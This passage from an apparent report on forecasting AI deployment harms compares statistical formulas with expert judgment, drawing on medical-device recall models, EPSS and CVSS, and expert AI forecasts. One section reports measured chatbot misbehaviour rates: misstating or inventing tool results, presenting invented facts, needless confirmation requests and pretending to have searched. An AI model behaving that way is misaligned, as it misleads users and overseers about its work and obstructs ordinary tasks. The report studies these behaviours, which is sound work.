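| Every device with a safety report | 21 |

The last row would be the best single rule by a wide margin if the reports had existed before the recalls.

### Models with fitted weights

Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies a device's odds of recall by a factor for each feature. Odds are the probability of recall divided by the probability of no recall. The factor was 2.8 for devices without clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). The model also included medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

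A hypothetical device with a 2% risk of recall, made by a private company that validated it, has recall odds of 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. Without validation, the odds would be 0.0204 × 2.8 = 0.057, a risk of 5.4%. If the maker were also a public company, the odds would be 0.337, a risk of 25%. The last figure assumes that the two factors' effects on the odds multiply, and the paper does not report a test of that assumption.

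Logistic regression asks only whether a device had a recall, so it treats a device with ten uneventful years like one with ten uneventful weeks. Ren and colleagues used a survival model, which predicts the time until recall and counts each unrecalled device only for as long as they could follow it. The model gives the probability that device i has a recall by time t:

Fᵢ(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ₀)^α × exp(ηᵢ)), where ηᵢ = β₀ + Σ βⱼxᵢⱼ

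Each xᵢⱼ is a feature of the device, usually 1 for present and 0 for absent, and βⱼ is its weight. The hazard is the rate of recall among devices that have not yet been recalled. A feature multiplies the hazard by exp(βⱼ), its hazard ratio. The scale λ₀ sets how quickly recalls arrive overall, and the shape α determines whether the hazard rises with age (α > 1), falls (α < 1) or stays constant (α = 1).

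Ren and colleagues had more than 30 candidate features and only 43 recalls, so an ordinary fit would have produced large weights by luck. They dealt with this by using a regularised horseshoe prior, a starting assumption that most weights are close to zero and a few may be large. In its standard form, each weight comes from a normal distribution around zero with variance:

vⱼ = c²τ²sⱼ² / (c² + τ²sⱼ²)

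Here τ is small and shared by all features, so it pulls every weight towards zero. Each feature also has its own sⱼ, which is usually near 1 but occasionally very large, so its weight can stay large when the data are strong enough. The constant c limits how large the weight can get. With τ = 0.05 and c = 2, for example, a weight with sⱼ = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the feature's hazard ratio almost certainly lies between 0.85 and 1.2. At sⱼ = 40, the standard deviation is 1.4, and a hazard ratio of 4 would not be unusual. The team had to guess how many features matter. They tried 5, 10 and 15, found little difference in fit, and used 5.

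Their published risks can be reproduced roughly by hand. They describe a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware. With a clinical study and no safety reports, its chance of recall within a year is 3.69%. Now suppose a European notice reports a usage problem, meaning that people did not use the device as the maker expected. The hazard ratios are 4.28 for a device that appears only in the European notices and 3.33 for a usage problem, and they multiply to 14.3. The new risk is:

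1 − (1 − 0.0369)^14.3 ≈ 42%

Ren and colleagues give 39.4%, which differs slightly because they average over the uncertainty in all the weights at once. Their 95% interval runs from 7% to 95%. An inspector could safely rank such a device above one with no reports, but should not plan a budget around the 39%.

The intervals for single features are wide too. Ren and colleagues treat a feature as evidence of higher or lower risk if the model gives at least an 80% probability that its hazard ratio is on the corresponding side of 1. Without a shrinkage prior, a feature with no effect would pass this test about 40% of the time. The prior lowers that figure by an unknown amount. Eleven features passed, but only two have 95% intervals that exclude 1. These are the combination of software with hardware (4.45, from 1.92 to 10.66) and an entry in the European notices alone (4.28, from 1.01 to 13.10).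 The model also links reports of temperature and labelling problems with a lower risk of recall, but those results rest on one and two recalled devices, respectively, and don't justify inspecting a device less because it overheats.

Clinical studies also matter less in this model than in Lee and colleagues' regression. In the raw counts that Ren and colleagues used, the odds of recall are about 3.1 times as high without a reported study, close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8. In the fitted model, the hazard ratio is 1.39 when the file does not mention a study, and the published risks imply about 1.3 when the file states that there was none. Part of the drop must come from the prior, which pulls weights towards zero. The rest may come from hardware, which Lee and colleagues did not include. If devices with hardware are less likely to have a reported study, the odds ratio of 2.8 partly reflects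 the effect of hardware, and requiring a study would prevent fewer recalls than that ratio suggests.

### How far to trust the recall models

The strongest predictor of a recall, whether a device had a safety report, may not predict recalls at all, because the reports may have come after them. Ren and colleagues counted any report up to August 2024 and do not report checking that it came before the recall. The European notices are especially doubtful, because manufacturers issue them to announce corrective actions, and the FDA defines a recall as the removal or correction of a product. When a company fixes a fault worldwide, the European notice and the American recall can be two records of the same event. Publicity about a recall may also prompt hospitals to report old problems.

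The researchers could settle the matter by taking every device six months after authorisation, dropping those already recalled, using only the reports filed by then, and forecasting recalls over the following year. The last row of the inspection table would probably then contain fewer than 21 recalled devices. Hardware and clinical studies don't have this problem, since both are on file when the FDA authorises the device.

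Neither paper reports a test on new devices, an AUC or a calibration check. Their odds and hazard ratios describe the devices used to estimate them, and a model with 30 features and only 43 recalls usually predicts less well on new cases. Device age might be one source of error. Ren and colleagues' risks grow almost in proportion to time, from 0.31% at 30 days to 3.69% at 365, so α must be close to 1 and the hazard nearly constant. In Lee and colleagues' figures, the risk falls by about half after the first year. If that is right, Ren and colleagues' model would overestimate the risk for older devices.

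The odds ratio of 5.9 for public companies may have little to do with quality. These companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure leads to hasty launches, but their regression does not include the number of units sold. If each unit in use had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of exposing a fault that leads to a recall, a device with 10 units in use would have a 1.0% annual risk of recall, and a device of identical quality with 60 units would have a 5.8% risk. The odds ratio between them would be about 6.

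Whether this matters depends on the question. A regulator who wants to forecast recalls can use company type as a feature, regardless of why it predicts them. But the same feature would mislead a hospital that wants to know which of two scan readers is more likely to harm its next patient, because the hospital needs a rate per scan.

A recall is also an imperfect stand-in for harm. Chen and colleagues explain that it is usually voluntary and may be a correction that leaves the product in use. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which could injure patients, but the category doesn't show whether any did. A careful company may recall a device over a fault that a careless one would ignore, and Lee and colleagues left out software updates that nobody labelled as recalls. A recall also usually concerns the product rather than one hospital's use of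 it, so even a perfect forecast of recalls couldn't distinguish the risk at two emergency departments that run the same triage tool, one with trained staff and one without.

The recorded causes need similar caution. Ren and colleagues write that deviations in use "most often triggered recalls", on the basis that usage problems were the most common type of safety report among recalled devices. In the 162 recalls of AI devices that Chen and colleagues examined, companies attributed 68 to software design and 2 to use error, while 37 were still under investigation. A confusing screen can count as a user's mistake in a safety report and as a design fault in a recall record.

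### Forecasting from tests before release

Models that predict product recalls rely on what is known about a product from the outside. A developer, or a hospital with access to the software, can also run the system before release and count its failures. The test cases have to resemble real use, but developers often choose prompts that made earlier models fail. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

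Williams and colleagues tried to make their test resemble real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. An automated grader then checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used the share of bad replies as the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with that model. The study covers four models released between August 2025 and March 2026 and about 1.3 million conversations.

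For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts before the release. It improved the method afterwards and registered new forecasts in April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The later forecasts were therefore blind to the results, though not made before release. These are four of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (no-change forecast) | Simulation forecast | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
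|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first two rows, the simulation revealed large changes that the old figures could not have shown. In the last row, its estimate was off by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change was off by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product.

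Over all 20 kinds, the simulation did not beat the no-change rule. It scored better on 11, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Earlier versions of the analysis also found no significant advantage. The team reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates across three releases, on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change rule, which uses the previous model's rates.

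Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer than the no-change rule for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair point about where simulation could help, but the selection favours the simulation, because the no-change rule is bound to be wrong by at least that factor on those kinds. Nobody knows beforehand which kinds they will be. Among the nine more stable kinds, the simulation came closer for only three. Its record on direction is more persuasive. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least the same factor, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases across three releases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. The no-change rule can't predict a direction, so a developer has reason to keep both methods.

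Outsiders usually can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate, which is enough to separate common failures from rare ones. The errors were far larger for failures that involve tools and multi-step tasks, which are scarce in WildChat.

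When a vendor updates its note-taker, a hospital group could use the same method by running last month's recordings through the new version. The group should also have people check a sample of the labels. In the OpenAI study, the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so they would still agree if the grader consistently missed a type of error.

Simulation also misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a test of 1 million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures without having seen one. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that looks safe may produce a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. The team, mostly from the AI company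 Anthropic, estimates the probability of a harmful reply for each test query and studies how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of a quarter for a tenfold increase in queries. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 3.89, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have p = e^−3.89, or about 2%.

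Jones and colleagues tested this on attempts to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method that fitted a line, and underestimating risk is the more dangerous mistake before a release.

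The simulated deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times as large as the test sets, whereas real ones can involve billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also varied only the number of queries, not their kind. If the hospital group tests its triage tool on adults and then opens it to a children's ward, the extended line no longer applies, even if it was accurate for adults.

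## How experts and formulas compare where outcomes are known

A statistical baseline is of little use to the hospital group if its safety officer can already rank the tools better by judgment alone. Nobody appears to have published a study in which experts and a model forecast the same later harms from AI deployments. In other fields, formulas have usually matched or outperformed experts.

### The record in other fields

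Meehl had about 20 comparisons of formal and informal prediction when he published his book in 1954, according to Grove and Meehl. By 1996 the two had 136, and they concluded that the formal method was almost always at least as accurate as the informal one. In a preface from that year, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician.

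In a typical comparison, a practitioner and a formula predict the same outcome for the same people. Both work from a file that might hold test results, a life history and an interviewer's ratings. These studies therefore mainly test how well people combine information, not how well they gather it.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. If that is a relative gain, 60 correct forecasts in every 100 would become 66. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Together with Meehl's 5%, this suggests that about half the studies, or somewhat more, were close to a tie. A formula that ties with an expert is still useful if it costs less than the expert's time, though collecting the data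 also costs money.

A later meta-analysis, limited to predictions by mental health practitioners, covered 67 studies from 56 years. In its most rigorous group of studies, formulas were 13% more accurate than practitioners. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available. Both percentages are averages over very different tasks, so the hospital group can't assume its own formula would have the same advantage.

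### Why formulas tend to win

A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a person's answer can drift with tiredness or with whatever case came before. Suppose the safety officer rates all 100 tools in January and again in March, without looking at her old ratings, and nothing about the tools has changed. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.6, then 60% of the variation in her ratings comes from a stable way of judging and 40% is drift. As long as the drift has nothing to do with harm, it lowers her accuracy by the square root of the stable share:

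correlation of her ratings with harm = √0.6 × correlation of her stable judgement with harm

If her stable judgement had a correlation of 0.40 with harm, the correlation for her actual ratings would be 0.77 × 0.40 = 0.31. A clerk with no medical knowledge who wrote down her usual rule and applied it to every tool would achieve 0.40. In the earlier example with three warning signs, replacing the ideal weights with equal ones lowered the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.37, so drift can reduce the correlation more than crude weights do.

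A fitted formula also weights each sign by how strongly it was associated with harm in the past. A person rarely sees enough outcomes to learn those weights, and one memorable case can influence their judgment more than all the others. If the worst incident of the officer's career involved a tool from a small start-up, she may distrust start-ups for years, even if the records show no difference between small and large vendors.

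People also tend to neglect the base rate. Suppose that 5 of the 100 tools are harmful, and that 80% of harmful tools and 20% of harmless ones show a sudden rise in staff complaints. About 4 harmful and 19 harmless tools will show the rise, so a tool that shows it has a 4/23, or 17%, chance of being harmful. A formula fitted to past cases accounts for the base rate. An officer who forgets it might put the chance at 80%. Her probabilities will be far too high, though her ranking of the tools may still be fine. The ranking suffers when base rates differ between groups, for example if scan readers fail five times as often as note-takers and she judges both by their complaints alone.

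### Severity scores and exploit forecasts

Among fields with plentiful data on outcomes, software security is the closest parallel to AI deployment. Companies know of far more vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) than they can fix. Two public scores help them choose which to fix, one designed by experts and the other produced by a model trained on data.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. An analyst answers fixed questions about a vulnerability, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network or needs an account, and how much damage an attack could do. A formula then turns the answers into a score. The formula always gives the same score for the same answers, but the analysts' answers can still vary. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users and a follow-up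 with 59 participants. In the follow-up, 68% gave the same vulnerabilities different severity ratings than they had in the survey. The 68% is a share of participants, so the share of individual ratings that changed may be lower.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which uses 1,477 features, including the vendor, the age of the vulnerability, published attack code and mentions on Twitter. The model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. The team trained it on data from November 2021 to October 2022 and tested it on attacks in December 2022, when attackers targeted almost 8,000 of about 192,000 known vulnerabilities.

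Jacobs and colleagues compare rules by effort, coverage and efficiency. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that a rule selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that it selects, and efficiency is the share of its selections that attackers exploited. At an effort of about 15%, or 28,000 vulnerabilities, the results were:

| Rule for choosing about 15% of vulnerabilities | Coverage | Efficiency |
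|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15% | about 4% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or higher | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, second version | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS, third version | 90.4% | 24.1% |

The rows are slightly inconsistent. If every rule selects 28,000 vulnerabilities, the CVSS figures imply a total of about 5,100 exploited vulnerabilities, while the figures for the third version of EPSS imply about 7,500. With the larger total, CVSS would have either a coverage of about 23% or an efficiency of about 9%. EPSS would be far ahead in both cases.

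EPSS also required much less work than the CVSS rule for similar coverage. Fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or higher covered 82.1% of exploited vulnerabilities but meant fixing 58.1% of all known ones. EPSS reached about the same coverage by fixing 7.3% of them. Even the first version, which used only 16 features and could run in a spreadsheet, reduced the work. According to *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), it reached 62.7% coverage with 1,091 fixes, while the CVSS rule required 2,773.

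EPSS's probabilities were also well calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call "objectively very low". Because so few vulnerabilities are exploited, a forecast that gave every vulnerability the base rate would also score low, at about 0.04. EPSS's score is about 60% lower than that, which is still impressive.

### What the software comparison leaves open

These results come from the people who built EPSS, and CVSS was at a disadvantage because it describes the flaw itself in its base score and doesn't try to predict attacks. Art Manion, who helped to develop CVSS, made this complaint in his slides *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017). He was looking for information to support risk decisions and found only "proximate severity and impact". According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon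 University's Software Engineering Institute argued that too many organisations treat base scores as a measure of the risk they face.

A hospital group could easily make the same mistake. If its risk register rates each tool by how badly a patient could be hurt, the triage tool will rank above the note-taker, even if the triage tool almost never fails. Those ratings may be accurate measures of severity but poor predictors of which tools the group will have to withdraw.

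EPSS estimates neither the impact of an attack nor the effect of an organisation's own defences, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out. It also counts any recorded attempt, whether or not the attack succeeded or the target even had the flaw. Many of these attempts are rare. In Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of the exploited vulnerabilities never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations. Because the two scores have opposite gaps, security teams often combine them, as *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes.

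The two scores also use different information. EPSS takes the CVSS ratings as inputs and adds later information, so its lead may not come from its learned weights alone. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) traces a vulnerability published in December 2025. A week later, its CVSS score was 9.9 and its EPSS probability was 3.5%. By day 30, the EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%, while the CVSS score in use had fallen to 8.8 because ratings from a different provider took precedence. In March 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the vulnerability to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

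Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a harder test than EPSS's builders did. They took newly published vulnerabilities and reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They then counted how many of the top 5% on each score entered CISA's catalogue over the next 180 days, leaving out any already in it.

| Publication period | Selected by each score | Later entered the catalogue | Found by EPSS | Found by CVSS |
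|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

In the first period, EPSS found 14 vulnerabilities that CVSS missed, and CVSS found 3 that EPSS missed. If the cases were independent and the scores equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Martinuz and Ceravolo did not run this significance test, because the cases may not be independent. In the second period the split was 1 to 2, which is too few cases to show which score is better.

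Ties make the CVSS results even less certain. So many vulnerabilities scored exactly 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule favouring earlier publication filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places in 2025. Under other tie-breaking rules, CVSS could have had between 3 and 9 finds in 2025 and between 1 and 5 in early 2026. EPSS therefore leads in 2025 under any rule, but the order in early 2026 depends on the rule used. A hospital group that rates its tools from 1 to 5 would have the same problem if 40 tools scored 5 and it could inspect only 15.

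EPSS's coverage was much lower in 2025 (40%) than in its builders' test (90%), partly because Martinuz and Ceravolo selected fewer vulnerabilities and used a different outcome. The earlier test also included old vulnerabilities, many of which attackers had probably been using for years. A rule that repeated the previous month's list might have done well there too, but Jacobs and colleagues didn't include it among the six simple rules they tried. The test on new vulnerabilities is more relevant to a regulator assessing newly launched AI tools, and both scores together missed more than half of the vulnerabilities that later entered the catalogue.

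### A formula that failed

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, introduced a statistical tool called Intelligent Monitoring in 2013 to help it decide which hospitals to inspect first. The tool scored each NHS trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals, on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistle-blower reports and staff flu vaccinations. Each indicator received 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The risk score was the total divided by the worst possible total:

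R = Σsᵢ / 2n

Here sᵢ is the score on indicator i and n is the number of indicators that apply to the trust. A trust with 150 indicators, 12 of them at "risk" and 3 at "elevated risk", would score (12 + 6)/300 = 6%. The CQC sorted the scores into six bands, with 7% or more in the highest-risk band.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the ratings that large inspection teams gave an average of 77 days later. Of the 103 inspections, 82 ended in a poor rating, either "requires improvement" or "inadequate".

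| Risk according to the tool | Rated well | Rated poorly | Share rated poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (bands 1 to 3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low (bands 4 to 6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The tool's high-risk group of 50 contained 39 poor ratings, while 50 of these inspections chosen at random would have contained about 40. The AUC was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Griffiths and colleagues also report that the tool was right in only 47.6% of cases, but this figure overstates the failure, because there were 82 poor ratings and only 50 trusts marked high-risk, so even a perfect ranking would have been right in only 69% of cases.

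The tool did somewhat better at finding the 13 inspections that ended in "inadequate", the worst rating. The highest-risk band contained 27 inspections, including 6 of the 13, whereas a random 27 would include about 3.4. This result came from the best of four ways of dividing the bands, and it was still not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). The AUC for identifying "inadequate" inspections was 0.62 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.78). Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the tool can't predict the results of inspections. For the worst trusts, there is too little data to tell whether the tool is useless or moderately useful.

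Griffiths and colleagues can't tell from their data why the tool failed, but they suggest several possible reasons. Weighting all the indicators equally may have obscured the ones that mattered. Most of the data covered whole trusts, so the tool could have missed a single bad ward that inspectors would find. The inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable, or may have measured something different from the indicators. The CQC may also have used other intelligence to decide when to inspect some trusts, which could have made the tool look better or worse than it was.

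The CQC and the consultancy McKinsey chose the indicators after a broad consultation about which ones mattered most for monitoring risk, which makes the first explanation plausible. If only 15 of 150 independent indicators mattered, and those 15 mattered equally, the score's correlation with the best formula would be just 0.32, according to the earlier formula for equal-weight checklists.

Intelligent Monitoring was therefore consistent, but it lacked the other two advantages of a fitted formula, because its weights did not come from past inspections and its bands did not give the probability of a poor rating. Nobody asked inspectors to predict the ratings before their visits, so the tool's failure does not show that experts would have forecast better. The CQC later replaced it with a new statistical system to address the problems this research had found, according to *Using big data to detect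 failing hospitals*, an account by UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

### How far the record carries over to AI deployments

The advantage of learned weights is the hardest to transfer, because learning them requires records of past outcomes. By the end of 2022, EPSS's builders had records of attacks on 12,243 vulnerabilities. Ren and colleagues had records of 43 recalled devices, and the hospital group expects five withdrawals in two years.

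With so few outcomes, the group may not be able to tell which method is better, and could easily drop the better one after an unlucky two years. Suppose a formula truly catches 40% of harmful tools and the safety officer 12.5%, the rates at which EPSS and CVSS found vulnerabilities in 2025. If each method catches or misses each tool independently, and only five tools are harmful, the officer would catch at least as many as the formula about a quarter of the time.

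AI deployments also change quickly, which makes old weights less reliable. EPSS recalculates its scores every day, and its builders have replaced the model several times. The third version became slightly less accurate over two years, according to *Introducing EPSS v4*, a post by Empirical Security, which now supports the system. In June 2026 the company released a fifth version, which scored 0.633 on the same data where the fourth scored 0.514, according to its post *EPSS V5 Is Here*. On this scale, guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. The builders can refit the model because they observe attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, but a hospital group whose vendor has just replaced the model inside its triage tool has no comparable supply of outcomes for refitting a formula.

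Scarce outcomes and rapid change hurt experts' judgment too. The safety officer's sense of which tools are dangerous comes from past cases, many of which may involve versions that no longer exist. She can take account of an update as soon as she hears of it, while a formula can do so only if someone records the update as a feature. We can't tell from the older studies how much this advantage matters for AI, because they mostly dealt with people and with outcomes researchers could count.

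Consistency carries over best because it requires no outcomes. The group can write down the officer's rule today, apply it to every tool the same way and check whether two people rate the same tool alike. The CQC's experience is a reason to keep the list of signs short and to drop any that turn out to be unrelated to harm.

How much weight the group should give the record therefore depends on the harm. Misheard words in a note-taker are common and easy to count, so the record supports relying on a tested formula for them unless someone can show that an expert does better. For a rare harm such as a fatal triage error, there is much less evidence for either an expert or a formula without fitted weights.

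## How well experts have predicted the behaviour and effects of AI

Several groups have asked experts to forecast something about AI and later compared the forecasts with what happened. Most of these forecasts concern capability, such as whether a model will pass a difficult exam. The hospital group instead wants to know how a triage model will behave, for example whether it will invent a symptom to justify its decision. It also needs to know which deployment will cause harm, and that depends on staff and patients as well as the model. An adviser could be good at predicting capability but not behaviour or harm, so it matters which of these a track record covers.

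### A tournament with known answers

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They included experts in those fields and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the forecasters' scores on them.

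Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

Individual participants did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. For example, direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, so a forecast that the amount would stay near zero would have been much closer.

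When events are unlikely, the no-change rule can outscore a better forecaster in a short test. Suppose ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. The rule gives each a 0% chance, and a forecaster gives each 5%. The forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.0295 against 0.0300. But there is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster. For the same reason, a safety officer who gives every tool a small chance of causing harm will score worse in most short tests than a rule that predicts no harm.

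The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. Taking the median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but on AI nearly all the participants shared an error, which a median can't correct.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
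|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates. But the outcomes share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. The no-change rule would have missed this progress too, so its good overall result must have come from other questions.

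### Later forecasts of capability

Other forecasts made around the same time also underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a cash-prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

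By 2025 some forecasters had become much better at predicting benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey about the coming year:

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
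| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was more accurate than the no-change rule on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but less accurate on public concern. Respondents mostly found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. People who expect rapid progress will forecast well in a year when it happens, so the improvement since 2022 may be due as much to who answered as to better forecasting. Epoch AI also suggests that forecasters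 did worse on real-world effects because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The hospital group has the same shortage of good data when it predicts harm.

### What happens when people use the tools

A forecast of an AI system's capability helps a hospital or a regulator only if capability determines what happens when the system is used. Two randomised trials give some idea of how well experts can predict what happens in use from what a system is capable of.

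METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the first with experienced software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report that 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The effect is the percentage change in average working time:

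S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The team gave outside experts a detailed description of the trial and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The 34 economists expected AI to cut working time by 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts expected 38%. Working time instead rose by 19%. The trial was small, but its 95% interval runs from a 2% to a 39% increase, which excludes both groups' forecasts.

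A statistical baseline might have failed as badly as the experts did. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on artificial coding tasks, in which AI cut working time by 56% and 21%. The average is 38.5%, almost exactly what the experts predicted, though there is no evidence that they reached their figure that way. The artificial tasks were a poor comparison for expert developers' work on large, mature projects.

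The developers themselves expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. Yet their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. They could tell long tasks from short ones but were wrong about whether AI helped. A safety officer might similarly rank tools well but misjudge what any of them does to patients. The comparison is limited, though, because developers see how long every task takes, while a safety officer rarely sees a harm.

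In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools (METR, 2026). Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. The experts' forecast of a 38% time saving was wrong for early 2025 but might be closer for later tools. A forecast about "AI coding tools" can't be scored fairly without a version or date.

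### Opposite errors in virology

Forecasts about virology are a clearer example of how much a test score can differ from an effect in use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most respondents predicted that it would be after 2030 when an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

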